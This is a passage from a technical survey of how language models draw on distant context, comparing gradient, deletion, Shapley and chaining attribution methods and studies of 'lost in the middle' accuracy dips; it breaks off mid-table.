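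Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, tested the Routing Transformer, which accepts about 8,000 tokens, on old books. Its overall perplexity stopped improving beyond 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens had no notable effect on it. But distant text did help the model predict about a tenth of the tokens tested, those that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back. These kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, Sun and colleagues changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V". The loss for the "V" in the real next heading, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

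Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, turned shortening into a score for each token. They lengthen the context backwards by one token at a time and record how much closer the prediction comes to the one from the full context:

$$\Delta_c = D_{c-1} - D_c, \qquad D_c = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_c)$$

Here $p_c$ is the prediction from the last $c$ tokens, so $\Delta_c$ is the score of the token $c$ places back from the predicted word. In two GPT-2 models and the larger GPT-J, the average size of the score fell roughly as a power of distance over contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. Cífka and Liutkus suggest that distant tokens are less likely to contain information that the later text lacks.

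Newer models benefit from text beyond the earlier limits of 200 and 2,000 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six books. Each doubling of the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the average loss. For Yi-6B, the loss fell from 2.105 to 2.015 over that range, which makes the correct token about 9 percent more probable in a typical case.

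The gains were spread over many tokens. When Hu and colleagues doubled Yi's context from 2,000 tokens, 53 percent of tokens became more probable and 44 percent became less probable. When they doubled it from 32,000, the figures were 40 and 35 percent. These counts include even tiny changes, so they don't contradict the finding that few tokens depend strongly on distant text. The models also became more confident with longer contexts even when their predictions were wrong, so increased confidence may account for some of the gain.

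Theory also predicts small average gains. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 proof that if a text's past and future share only a limited amount of information, ever longer contexts can bring only marginal average benefits. A flat average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use distant text. None of these experiments used contexts close to the million-token windows of current models.

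### How much nearby text is enough

*Short-Context Dominance* instead looks for the shortest stretch of recent text that is enough for a prediction. The study tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on texts of up to 7,000 tokens from six collections, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. It hid the earlier text by masking attention, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for the model to predict the correct next token confidently.

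For most of these predictions, the opening of the document does not determine which word the model ranks first, even when the opening has a high gradient norm. But the study counted only predictions that were correct and confident with the full text. This excludes predictions that are difficult even with the full text, and some of those may need distant text most.

A stricter test compared whole probability distributions. It measured the shortest stretch of recent text that gave a distribution within a set Jensen–Shannon distance of the one from the full text. With a threshold of 0.2, short stretches were still the most common, though less strongly so. At 0.1, the lengths were spread much more evenly, and for shorter documents they had a U shape because many predictions needed either very little text or almost all of it. This U shape describes how much text predictions need, so it differs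 from primacy and recency in an influence curve.

The two tests show that distant text can leave the model's most likely word unchanged while changing the probabilities of other words. A gradient score can reflect these changes, depending on which output is used to compute the gradient.

### The blank-out test

A more direct comparison is the test in which Herasimchyk and colleagues set one embedding to zero, leaving all positions and the causal mask unchanged. They keep the model's original top-ranked word fixed and measure the change in its logit:

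$$b_j(x) = \big|\, z_{y}(x) - z_{y}(x^{(-j)}) \,\big|$$

where $x^{(-j)}$ is the text with embedding $j$ blanked out and $y$ is the original top-ranked word. They turn these scores into curves as they do with gradients, again for texts of 256 tokens.

Across ten models, the Wasserstein distance between the blank-out and gradient curves averaged 0.06, ranging from 0.03 for the largest MPT model, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 to 0.10 for Falcon. The distance from the blank-out curves averaged 0.10 for rollout with measured residual weights, compared with 0.64 for rollout without residual connections and 0.63 for rollout with a fixed residual weight of one half. The broad distribution of influence along the text therefore does not depend on using gradients.

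Agreement about the exact shape is less certain. For example, a U-shaped curve with 22 percent of the influence in each of the first and last tenths of the text, and 7 percent in each of the other eight tenths, also has a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 from a flat curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues warn that a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that two curves have the same shape. Comparing the shares of the first and last tenths directly would show whether both peaks remain.

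The two measures also share features that make them more likely to agree. Neither can be negative, so a token counts whether it helps or harms the prediction. Both register any disturbance, even one unrelated to the token's meaning. For example, blanking out the first token may disrupt an attention sink and change the logit even if the word itself was irrelevant.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

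Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, uses Llama-3.1-8B mainly as an instrument for measuring structure in text. For each document, Barenholtz takes a 30-token passage from the middle and reveals more and more of the text before it, doubling the length from 1 token to 1,024. A second run reveals the same tokens in random order. The influence at distance $d$ is the difference between the two gains:

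$$P(d) = m_d^{\text{intact}} - m_d^{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad m_d = \frac{\mathrm{ppl}_{c_{i-1}} - \mathrm{ppl}_{c_i}}{c_i - c_{i-1}}$$

Here $\mathrm{ppl}_{c_i}$ is the perplexity of the passage given the $c_i$ tokens before it. The distance $d$ is the geometric mean of the two context lengths.

$P(d)$ fell in a similar way across ten collections of writing and speech from six language families, roughly as one divided by distance, with an average exponent of 1.04. At an exponent of exactly 1, tokens 10 to 100 places back have the same total influence as those 100 to 1,000 places back. When Barenholtz measured log-probability instead of perplexity, the average exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold stretch of distance would have about two thirds of the influence of the one before. The exponents for individual collections ranged from 0.75 to 1.31, and each fit used only seven points.

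Subtracting the shuffled result was essential because perplexity also seemed to fall as a power of context length on sequences of random tokens, which have no long-range dependencies. The model presumably needs some text before it can adjust its predictions to random tokens. With the shuffled result subtracted, $P(d)$ was near zero for these sequences. Cífka and Liutkus did not subtract such a baseline, so part of the power-like decline they found may reflect this kind of adjustment.

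$P(d)$ cannot show whether a model favours early positions. The newly revealed text always comes at the start of the input, so a preference for the first position would affect every distance. Much of that effect would also cancel out when Barenholtz subtracts the shuffled result.

Barenholtz therefore ran a separate test on English fiction and TED talk transcripts, deleting one earlier sentence at a time. Within the nearest 32 tokens, about 90 percent of deletions made the passage harder to predict. Beyond 500 tokens, 55 to 60 percent did, not far above the 50 percent expected if deletions helped as often as they harmed.

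To separate position from distance, Barenholtz used windows of 25 sentences from 15 documents in each collection. For every distance in sentences, he subtracted the average influence at that distance and checked whether the remainder depended on position. It did not in the talks, but in fiction the first two sentences had slightly more influence than others at the same distance. The difference was about 0.05, a tenth or less of the average influence of a sentence. Barenholtz suggests that these sentences introduce people and things that the story mentions again later.

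### Why sentence deletion and gradients may disagree

Both kinds of measurement show a recency peak, but they differ on primacy. Gradient curves for ordinary web text peak clearly at the start, while deleting the first sentence has little or no special effect.

Part of the difference may arise because the scores are for single tokens, while the deletions remove whole sentences. To compare the two, researchers have to combine the token scores within each sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them. If the first token in a sentence scores 50 times as much as each of the other 24, the sentence's average is only about three times that of a sentence whose tokens all have the lower score.

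Deletion can also hide a peak that comes from a position rather than its content. Deleting the first sentence moves the next one to the start, where it can take over the first sentence's role. If the software adds a marker before the text, the marker stays in place and can still act as an attention sink. Blanking out an embedding leaves an empty vector at that position. Blanking could therefore have a large effect and deletion a small one if the model depends on having something at the start, but not on what the first sentence says.

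The effects of removing single words are also less consistent across models than those of removing sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how models respond to deletions in a set of yes-or-no questions. Its score for agreement between models was 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for single words. For one representative pair of models, the sizes of the internal changes after sentence deletions matched closely ($r^2 = 0.86$), but their directions relative to the answer did not ($r^2 = 0.20$). Curves that use only sizes may therefore look more consistent across models than the models' answers are.

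The sign also matters when changes are averaged. If removing an early token raises the loss by 0.1 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.1. Barenholtz averages signed changes, which measure how much a sentence helps. Gradient norms and the blank-out scores measure how strongly the output reacts, so random reactions add up instead of cancelling.

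The mathematics of Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, shows how the effect of a small change relates to that of a full removal. They give each token a weight $w_i$, which is 0 when the token is fully present and 1 when attention ignores it. The effect of removing token $i$ is then a series:

$$\phi(e_i) - \phi(0) = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \cdots$$

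where $\phi$ is the chosen output number, $e_i$ removes only token $i$, and all derivatives are those for the full text. The first term comes from a gradient, though one with respect to the token's weight rather than its embedding. If the remaining terms are small, the gradient predicts the effect of removal. If they are large, a token can have a small gradient and a large removal effect, or the reverse.

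Finally, the sentence test has limited power at long distances. In a window of 25 sentences, only the first can be 24 sentences away from the predicted one, so subtracting the average for that distance leaves it with zero, whatever its influence. The test therefore compares opening sentences with others mainly at shorter distances, while the gradient curves measure the influence of the start of the text on predictions at its end. Blanking out and deleting the same opening sentences in longer texts, and measuring both signed and absolute changes, would show which of these differences matters most.

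### When the same fact appears twice

Gradients can miss redundant text just as leave-one-out scores do. Suppose a story says on page 1 and again on page 40 that Ilse hid the key, and the model needs only one of these statements to answer a question about it. Let the output be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the weights from the previous formula, now for the two statements, a simple model of this case is

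$$\phi = 1 - w_1 w_2$$

Removing either statement alone leaves the output at 1, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient also misses this dependence, because the derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $-w_2$, which is zero while the second statement is present. Agreement between gradients and single removals therefore doesn't prove that either is right.

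Lengthening the context backwards, as Cífka and Liutkus do, gives a different result. The statement on page 40 enters first and gets all the credit, because the one on page 1 then adds nothing new. If long documents repeat most of their important facts, this method will produce a recency bias even for a model that treats all copies alike. Cífka and Liutkus therefore say that a high score means that the following text may lack the token's information, not that the token is important in isolation.

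Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit by considering every possible order in which the pieces could enter. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the formula for a piece $z$ among $N$ pieces:

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}} \sum_{|S| = k-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of pieces that does not include $z$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those pieces are present. Each statement about the key adds 1 when it enters first and 0 when it enters second, so each gets a credit of one half. With ten copies, each would get a tenth. The credits always add up to the total effect of the text.

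The equal split hides a different distinction. Suppose instead that page 1 says the key is in the blue box, page 40 says where the blue box is, and the model needs both statements to find the key:

| Method | Either statement is enough | Both statements are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Size of the gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Lengthen the context backwards | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
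| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The first number in each pair is for page 1. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although deleting page 1 would be harmless in one and ruin the answer in the other. Fully describing the model's dependence also requires measuring the effect of removing each page on its own.

### The cost of sharing the credit

Exact Shapley values require an output for every possible combination of pieces. For 25 sentences, this takes about 34 million runs, and for 1,000 tokens the number of runs has 302 digits. Sampling some of the combinations reduces the number of runs, but about half of each score still comes from texts with more than half their pieces missing, because the formula gives every size of $S$ the same weight. The model's behaviour on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles the complete text.

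Xiao and colleagues avoid these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. They store each context token with an embedding of the words before it, find the stored entries most similar to the current point in the answer, and predict the next token by a vote among them. An existing algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this kind of predictor in time that grows with the square of the number of entries. On two benchmarks for finding the source of an answer's words, the method improved accuracy by 11 to 23 percent over earlier methods.

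These scores describe the voting, which may differ from the language model's own computation. In this scheme, a context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. If the answer is "Ilse", then "Ilse" in the context could get a positive score, but "hid the key" could not, even if the model needed those words to find the name.

Liaw and colleagues reduce the cost of single removals instead. Their algorithm estimates all leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a number of model evaluations that grows as

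$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This number does not depend on the length of the text. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 215 times an unspecified constant. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it includes higher derivatives. The guarantee holds only if the terms of the series above shrink quickly enough. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B and tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task.

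Even with perfect estimates, both statements about Ilse would score zero. Deleting them together takes only one extra run, but someone first has to find out that they contain the same information.

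## Information passed on through later tokens

As a transformer processes a story, attention adds information about earlier tokens to the vectors at later ones. The final position can then get a name from page 1 by attending to a token on page 90, even if the text never repeats the name. Researchers may attribute the influence to page 1 or page 90, depending on where in the network they compute the score.

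### A relay in three steps

Consider the text "Ilse hid the key before she locked her door. The key was hidden by" and a toy model with three layers. In layer 1, "she" takes 90 percent of its new vector from "Ilse" and keeps 10 percent of its own. In layer 2, "her" takes 90 percent from "she". In layer 3, "by" takes 80 percent from "her". All other vectors stay as they are. With these weights held constant, the influence on the final vector is:

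| Where the score is computed | "Ilse" | "she" | "her" | "by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors entering layer 3 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Vectors entering layer 2 | 0% | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Embeddings | 65% | 7% | 8% | 20% |

The token "by" never attends to "Ilse", but 65 percent of its final vector comes from "Ilse". The first row shows only direct influence, which is the last step of the relay. The bottom row is a total derivative, which includes every path back to the embeddings and therefore relayed influence too.

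Gradient norms at the embeddings therefore account for information relayed through later tokens within a single run of the model. AT2 scores and attention weights from one layer do not. The layer conductance that Rahimi and colleagues measured misses any relay below the chosen layer.

The relay also makes the result of a removal test depend on what is removed. Blanking out the embedding of "her" removes only the 8 percent that the word itself supplies, while deleting the token removes the 80 percent that passes through its position, unless the information can take another route. Deleting a word can therefore have a large effect even if its meaning contributes almost nothing.

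### How far a sliding window could pass information

Relays matter most when a model cannot attend to distant text directly. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the general formula behind the earlier calculation for Gemma 4. If a transformer has $L$ layers, all with a window of $W$ tokens, the maximum distance is

$$R_L = L(W-1)$$

With 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens, the possible reach is 16,352 tokens.

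*LT2* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, estimates how much influence would survive if attention were uniform within each window. For a model without residual connections, it puts the effective reach at about $0.58\,W\sqrt{L}$, or 1,700 tokens in this example. However, this figure is the width of the band that holds most of the influence. The band would be centred about 8,200 tokens from the end, because each layer moves influence back by half a window on average.

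With residual connections, *LT2* arrives at a much shorter limit. If each layer keeps a share $\alpha$ of the old vector, information that needs several steps loses strength at every step:

$$P(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W \rceil}$$

where $P(d)$ is the influence at distance $d$. For $\alpha = 0.95$, influence would fall to 1 percent at about 1.5 windows, however many layers the model has. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that effective reach depends on the window and not on depth. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes slow growth with depth instead.

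This model does not support the claim that depth makes no difference, because $C$ has to grow with the number of layers. Information can move in two steps through any two layers, and 32 layers offer 496 such pairs. Counting these routes gives an average distance of $L(1-\alpha)(W-1)/2$, which grows in proportion to depth. In the example, the average is about 410 tokens, and roughly a sixth of the influence comes from beyond 1.5 windows. Most influence still comes from recent tokens, but the limit is less strict than estimated. Trained attention is also not uniform, and a few selective heads could pass on a name much more efficiently.

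### How much survives in practice

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can use such relays. During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The experiments kept only the newest 512 positions in this cache, although most of the models had not been designed to run that way. The keys and values left in the cache were not recomputed, so they were still the ones the model had computed when older text was available.

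Each prompt began with a secret code, continued with filler and ended with a question about the code. The models chose among four answers, so guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. In a control condition, the models received only the last 512 tokens as raw text and computed everything from scratch.

When the code was one position outside the final window, all five models scored 100 percent with the retained cache, compared with an average of 24.4 percent in the control. This doesn't yet demonstrate a relay, because the cache drops its oldest position only after processing the next token, so the last step could still read the code. From two positions outside, the code's own keys and values were gone:

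| Model | Short definition, 2 positions outside | Long definition, 10 positions outside |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

Llama, Mistral and Glimmer must have got the code from vectors at later tokens, which were computed while the code was still in the window. The results with the long definition also showed that a token's vector contains information about more than that token. When the code was the first token in the window and most of the phrase identifying it had dropped out, average accuracy was 95.8 percent with the retained cache and 40.2 percent in the control. Both conditions included the code, but only the retained vectors had been computed while the full definition was in the window.

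In a harder test, the text stated at the start that the code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared up to 1,024 filler tokens later. With at least 512 tokens in between and the code itself outside the window, Glimmer averaged 62.9 percent and Mistral 39.9 percent. The other models stayed close to chance. If a model guesses whenever it cannot retrieve the code, Glimmer retrieved it in about half of the trials and Mistral in about a fifth. The design as described has no decoy markers with wrong codes, so a model might retain the marked token because it stands out, without using the statement at the start.

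The farthest relevant text in these trials was about 1,800 tokens before the end, roughly a ninth of the possible reach of a 32-layer model. Accuracy had dropped a good deal at that distance. A wrong answer does not prove that the information was gone, since the model may have been unable to use what remained. Mistral and Glimmer have sliding-window attention in their original designs, so they may have learned to pass information on, but the five models differ in too many other ways for these trials to establish this.

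The experiment also shows how influence scores can be wrong. If the backward pass treats the cache as a constant, every token outside the cache scores zero, and the 512 cached positions get all the measured influence even when the answer came from outside. Qin and colleagues avoided this in XLNet by letting gradients flow into the memory.

### Why reasoning tokens absorb the prompt's influence

Models that reason before answering also pass information on by writing it down. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning counts as input, along with the prompt, when influence on the answer is scored. Suppose a model reads the story of the key and writes "The first sentence names Ilse, so the answer is". It can then copy the name from a few tokens back, and the name in the prompt gets a low score.

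*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in Qwen3-8B on a task that required several retrieval steps. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the influence rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. Meanwhile, the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by score fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent. These figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

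The high scores for reasoning tokens are correct, since replacing "Ilse" with "Omar" in the written reasoning would probably change the answer, even if the prompt still contained "Ilse". But a reader who asks which part of a contract led to an answer wants to know what produced the reasoning.

### Where the gradient path breaks

A total derivative does not fully solve this problem. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, set out the path from one generated token to the next:

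$$h_t \rightarrow z_t \rightarrow o_t \rightarrow e_t \rightarrow h_{t+1}$$

The vector $h_t$ gives the logits $z_t$, from which the model samples the token $o_t$. The embedding $e_t$ of that token then helps to determine the next vector. Sampling is discrete, so it has no ordinary derivative. The backward pass therefore treats the sampled tokens as fixed, though it can still follow attention from later positions to earlier ones. It includes what the prompt contributed to the vectors at the reasoning positions but omits the prompt's effect on which tokens the model sampled.

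Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the prediction and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. When the model gives almost all the probability to one token, a small change in the logits will not change which token it predicts, so the missing part is small.

That is reassuring for training, which is their subject, but much less so for explaining an answer. A model copying "Ilse" from the prompt may be 99.9 percent certain of the name. Tiny changes to the prompt's embeddings would then leave the written name unchanged, while replacing "Ilse" with "Omar" in the prompt would almost certainly change it. The missing derivative is therefore near zero in the cases where the prompt determines the word.

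One remedy is to explain the whole response instead of only the answer. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the score

$$F(x; y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the stored response, including its reasoning. Suppose masking "Ilse" in the prompt lowers the probability of the name in the reasoning from 95 to 1 percent. Given that reasoning, the probability of the same name in the answer falls only from 99 to 98 percent. The answer alone changes by 0.01 in log-probability, but the whole response changes by 4.56, because the sum includes the point where the name first entered the reasoning.

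DeltaTrace compares the original prompt with a copy in which all the selected tokens are masked, then divides the change in $F$ among those tokens. It uses the average slope between the two runs at each operation instead of derivatives, so the scores add up to the measured change and can be negative. Both runs use the same stored response, so the scores show how the prompt supports the words the model wrote, not what the model would have written from the masked prompt.

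### Chaining scores through the reasoning

Another approach is to follow the influence back step by step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does this with a method called CAGE. For each generated sentence, it scores all earlier sentences with an existing method, sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total. The resulting shares form a matrix $A$, and the total influence along all paths is

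$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many terms because a sentence can only draw on earlier ones. Suppose a reasoning sentence takes 80 percent of its influence from the prompt sentence "Ilse hid the key" and 20 percent from the prompt sentence "It rained all week". The answer takes 80 percent of its influence from the reasoning sentence and 10 percent directly from each prompt sentence, so the two prompt sentences have equal direct influence. When influence through the reasoning sentence is included, the first prompt sentence has $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 74$ percent and the second has 26 percent.

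The evaluation tested five scoring methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. One test added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and counted how many relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share. Chaining improved this measure by 40 percent on average, and in 17 of 20 comparisons. Part of the gain may come from smoothing, since chaining averages several sets of scores and the measure is higher when scores are spread evenly.

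Deletion tests give better evidence. They remove the highest-scoring sentences first and measure how quickly the original response becomes unlikely. Chaining did better in all 80 main comparisons, with average gains of 11 percent on two datasets and 16 percent on the maths problems.

Chaining at the level of tokens takes far more computation, because thousands of reasoning tokens each need their own scores. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, scores a whole span of tokens at once. It builds on ALTI, where a source token $j$ adds its value vector $v_j$ to position $i$ in proportion to the attention weight $a_{i,j}$. Since $v_j$ is the same for every position, the contributions to a span $S$ simplify to

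$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}$$

The method can add up the attention weights first and handle each value vector only once. For a response of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest competing method. This loses some detail, because opposite vectors within a span can cancel.

FlashTrace first scores the answer. It then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights and scores the reasoning as a new target. The prompt's final scores are

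$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Here $w^{(k)}$ contains the prompt's scores after $k$ steps back, and $\rho_k$ is the share still assigned to the reasoning. If the answer draws 10 percent from the prompt and 90 percent from the reasoning, and the reasoning draws 30 percent from the prompt, tracing back one step raises the prompt's share from 10 to 37 percent. Pan and colleagues stop after this step.

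On a task that required following a variable through four assignments in contexts of only 1,024 tokens, FlashTrace had a recovery rate of 75.5 percent, three times that of the best competing method. On questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, its recovery rate fell from 38.4 to 16.1 percent when it scored only the last token of the answer instead of the full answer. Influence curves usually explain just one next-token prediction, so a curve taken at the end of an answer may miss much of what the whole answer depends on.

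The benefit of the step back through the reasoning is less clear. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the main deletion score was 0.127 without this step and 0.128 with it, where lower is better. A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant, but FlashTrace's advantage on this dataset seems to come mostly from scoring spans. The deletion test uses only the ranking of tokens within the prompt, which can stay almost the same even when the extra step moves a lot of influence from the reasoning to the prompt. In that case, the step would raise the prompt's whole section of an influence curve without changing its shape much.

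Following every reasoning token separately improved the main deletion score, lowering it to 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. Liang and colleagues later reported 0.070 for DeltaTrace on the same questions, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace has an advantage on this test because it explains the probability of the whole response, which is also what the test measures. FlashTrace did better on the main deletion score when a prompt asked for several hidden facts at once.

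### What chaining assumes

Multiplying shares along a chain assumes that each step passes on information in the same proportions as it received it. A reasoning sentence such as "Ilse, tired of the rain, hid the key" draws on earlier mentions of both the name and the weather. If the answer uses only the name from that sentence, the multiplication still assigns some credit to the weather. Scores for whole sentences are especially prone to this error, but it can also affect scores for single tokens, because one token's vector can hold several pieces of information.

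CAGE also assumes that all influence ultimately comes from the prompt. Its shares sum to one at every step, so the prompt's scores do too. If the model adds a fact from its training, such as the capital of France, CAGE still divides the credit for that fact among the prompt's sentences. Setting negative scores to zero hides any text that made the answer less likely. The paper describes the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not the model's internal computation.

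CAGE and FlashTrace, like DeltaTrace, keep the generated text fixed. If the early reasoning had been worded differently, the model might have reached the same answer using other parts of the prompt. Estimating how a prompt passage affects the answer across possible responses requires removing the passage and generating new responses, preferably many.

### "The model uses only the last 2,000 tokens"

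Because later tokens can pass on information from earlier ones, the claim that a model uses only the last 2,000 tokens can mean several things. If the claim is based on attention weights at the final position, it describes which positions the model attends to at the last step, and the vectors at those positions may contain information from the whole document. A gradient curve that falls to zero 2,000 tokens back is stronger evidence, provided the gradient is computed through all layers back to the embeddings. Even then, the gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the embeddings and leaves out the prompt's effect on any words the model has already generated.

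Removing earlier text can support the claim, but the result depends on what is kept. Keeping the last 2,000 tokens as text and recomputing their vectors tests whether that text is enough. Keeping the vectors from the original run also keeps any information they absorbed from earlier text. In the secret-code experiment, Glimmer's accuracy rose from chance to near-perfect when the original vectors for the final 512 tokens were kept instead of recomputed.

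The claim can be true but misleading when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a model reads a contract of 100,000 tokens, writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and then answers. The last 2,000 tokens before the answer are all the model's own reasoning. Deleting the contract after the reasoning is written might not change the answer, but deleting it earlier would have removed the text the model needed to reason about.

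## Do low scores predict that a model will miss information?

If a model makes little use of the middle of its input, it should do worse on questions whose answer is there. Researchers can test this without influence scores by moving the same passage to different positions and counting the correct answers. Many models do worse when the passage is in the middle, but how much worse depends on the task and the surrounding text, and accuracy does not always rise and fall with the influence scores.

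The phrase "lost in the middle" is used for both kinds of dip. Huan and Yuan define it by influence. Their measure compares average influence per position in three regions:

$$\Delta = \min(\bar m_{\text{start}}, \bar m_{\text{end}}) - \bar m_{\text{middle}}$$

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, define it by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{LiMi} = (\mathrm{acc}_{\text{start}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{middle}}) + (\mathrm{acc}_{\text{end}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{middle}})$$

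LiMi is set to zero if the middle is not the worst position, so a model can have a LiMi of zero and still have a positive value on the other measure. Chowdhury links the two by tracing the dip in accuracy to the U-shaped gradients of untrained models, but does not claim that the bias is insurmountable.

### The 2023 result

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from the title of a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. The researchers moved the answer by reordering the passages, which left the rest of the text unchanged.

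The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, each with a shorter and a longer context window, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3 percent when it received only the passage with the answer and 56.1 percent when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

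In that last result, the wrong passages must have led the model to answer some questions wrongly that it would otherwise have got right, because a model that ignored every passage would have scored 56.1 percent. Low influence of the right passage therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

In a second test, the models had to return the value that belonged to a given key in a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT again did worst when the pair was in the middle, but Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. Placing the question both before and after the list made performance nearly perfect, probably because the causal mask lets the vectors at the pairs depend on the question only if it comes first. The models could therefore use text in the middle when the question came before it. The same change made little difference to the test with Wikipedia passages.

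### How the dip changes with length and task

Veseli and colleagues measured input length as a fraction of the context window. They hid short passages at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked six open models, with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, yes-or-no questions about them. The dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the dip disappeared because accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was at the end, second best in the middle and worst at the start.

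This could explain why some studies with inputs of about 100,000 tokens found no dip. *HELMET* (2024) had already reported that models often retrieved facts from the middle of long inputs (up to 128,000 tokens) better than from the start. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the dip may come from training mostly on short texts. An influence curve measured on a few hundred tokens does not reliably predict accuracy when the context window is nearly full.

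Veseli and colleagues also paired each question that required combining statements with one that required finding only one of them. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the paired retrieval question right, and 38 percent when it did not. When it got the retrieval question right, its reasoning accuracy varied much less with position. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds a statement. Some of the correct retrieval answers must have been lucky guesses, since guessing is right half the time.

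The dip can even reverse, depending on the type of task. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark that tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found the lowest accuracy in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence. The paper attributes this peak to superficial cues such as connecting words, so it may not reflect better comprehension.

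State space models do not follow a single pattern either. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Falcon Mamba 7B recalled early and late items better than those in the middle. The influence curves of other Mamba models decline steadily, which would not suggest good recall at the start, and Mamba-Codestral did poorly there in the needle test described earlier.

### How the surrounding text changes the dip

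Some of the largest differences come from the irrelevant text, or filler. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The filler consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. For the four newest models, accuracy changed by these percentage points when the problem moved from the end to the middle:

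| Model | Solved problems, 8,000 tokens | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 |
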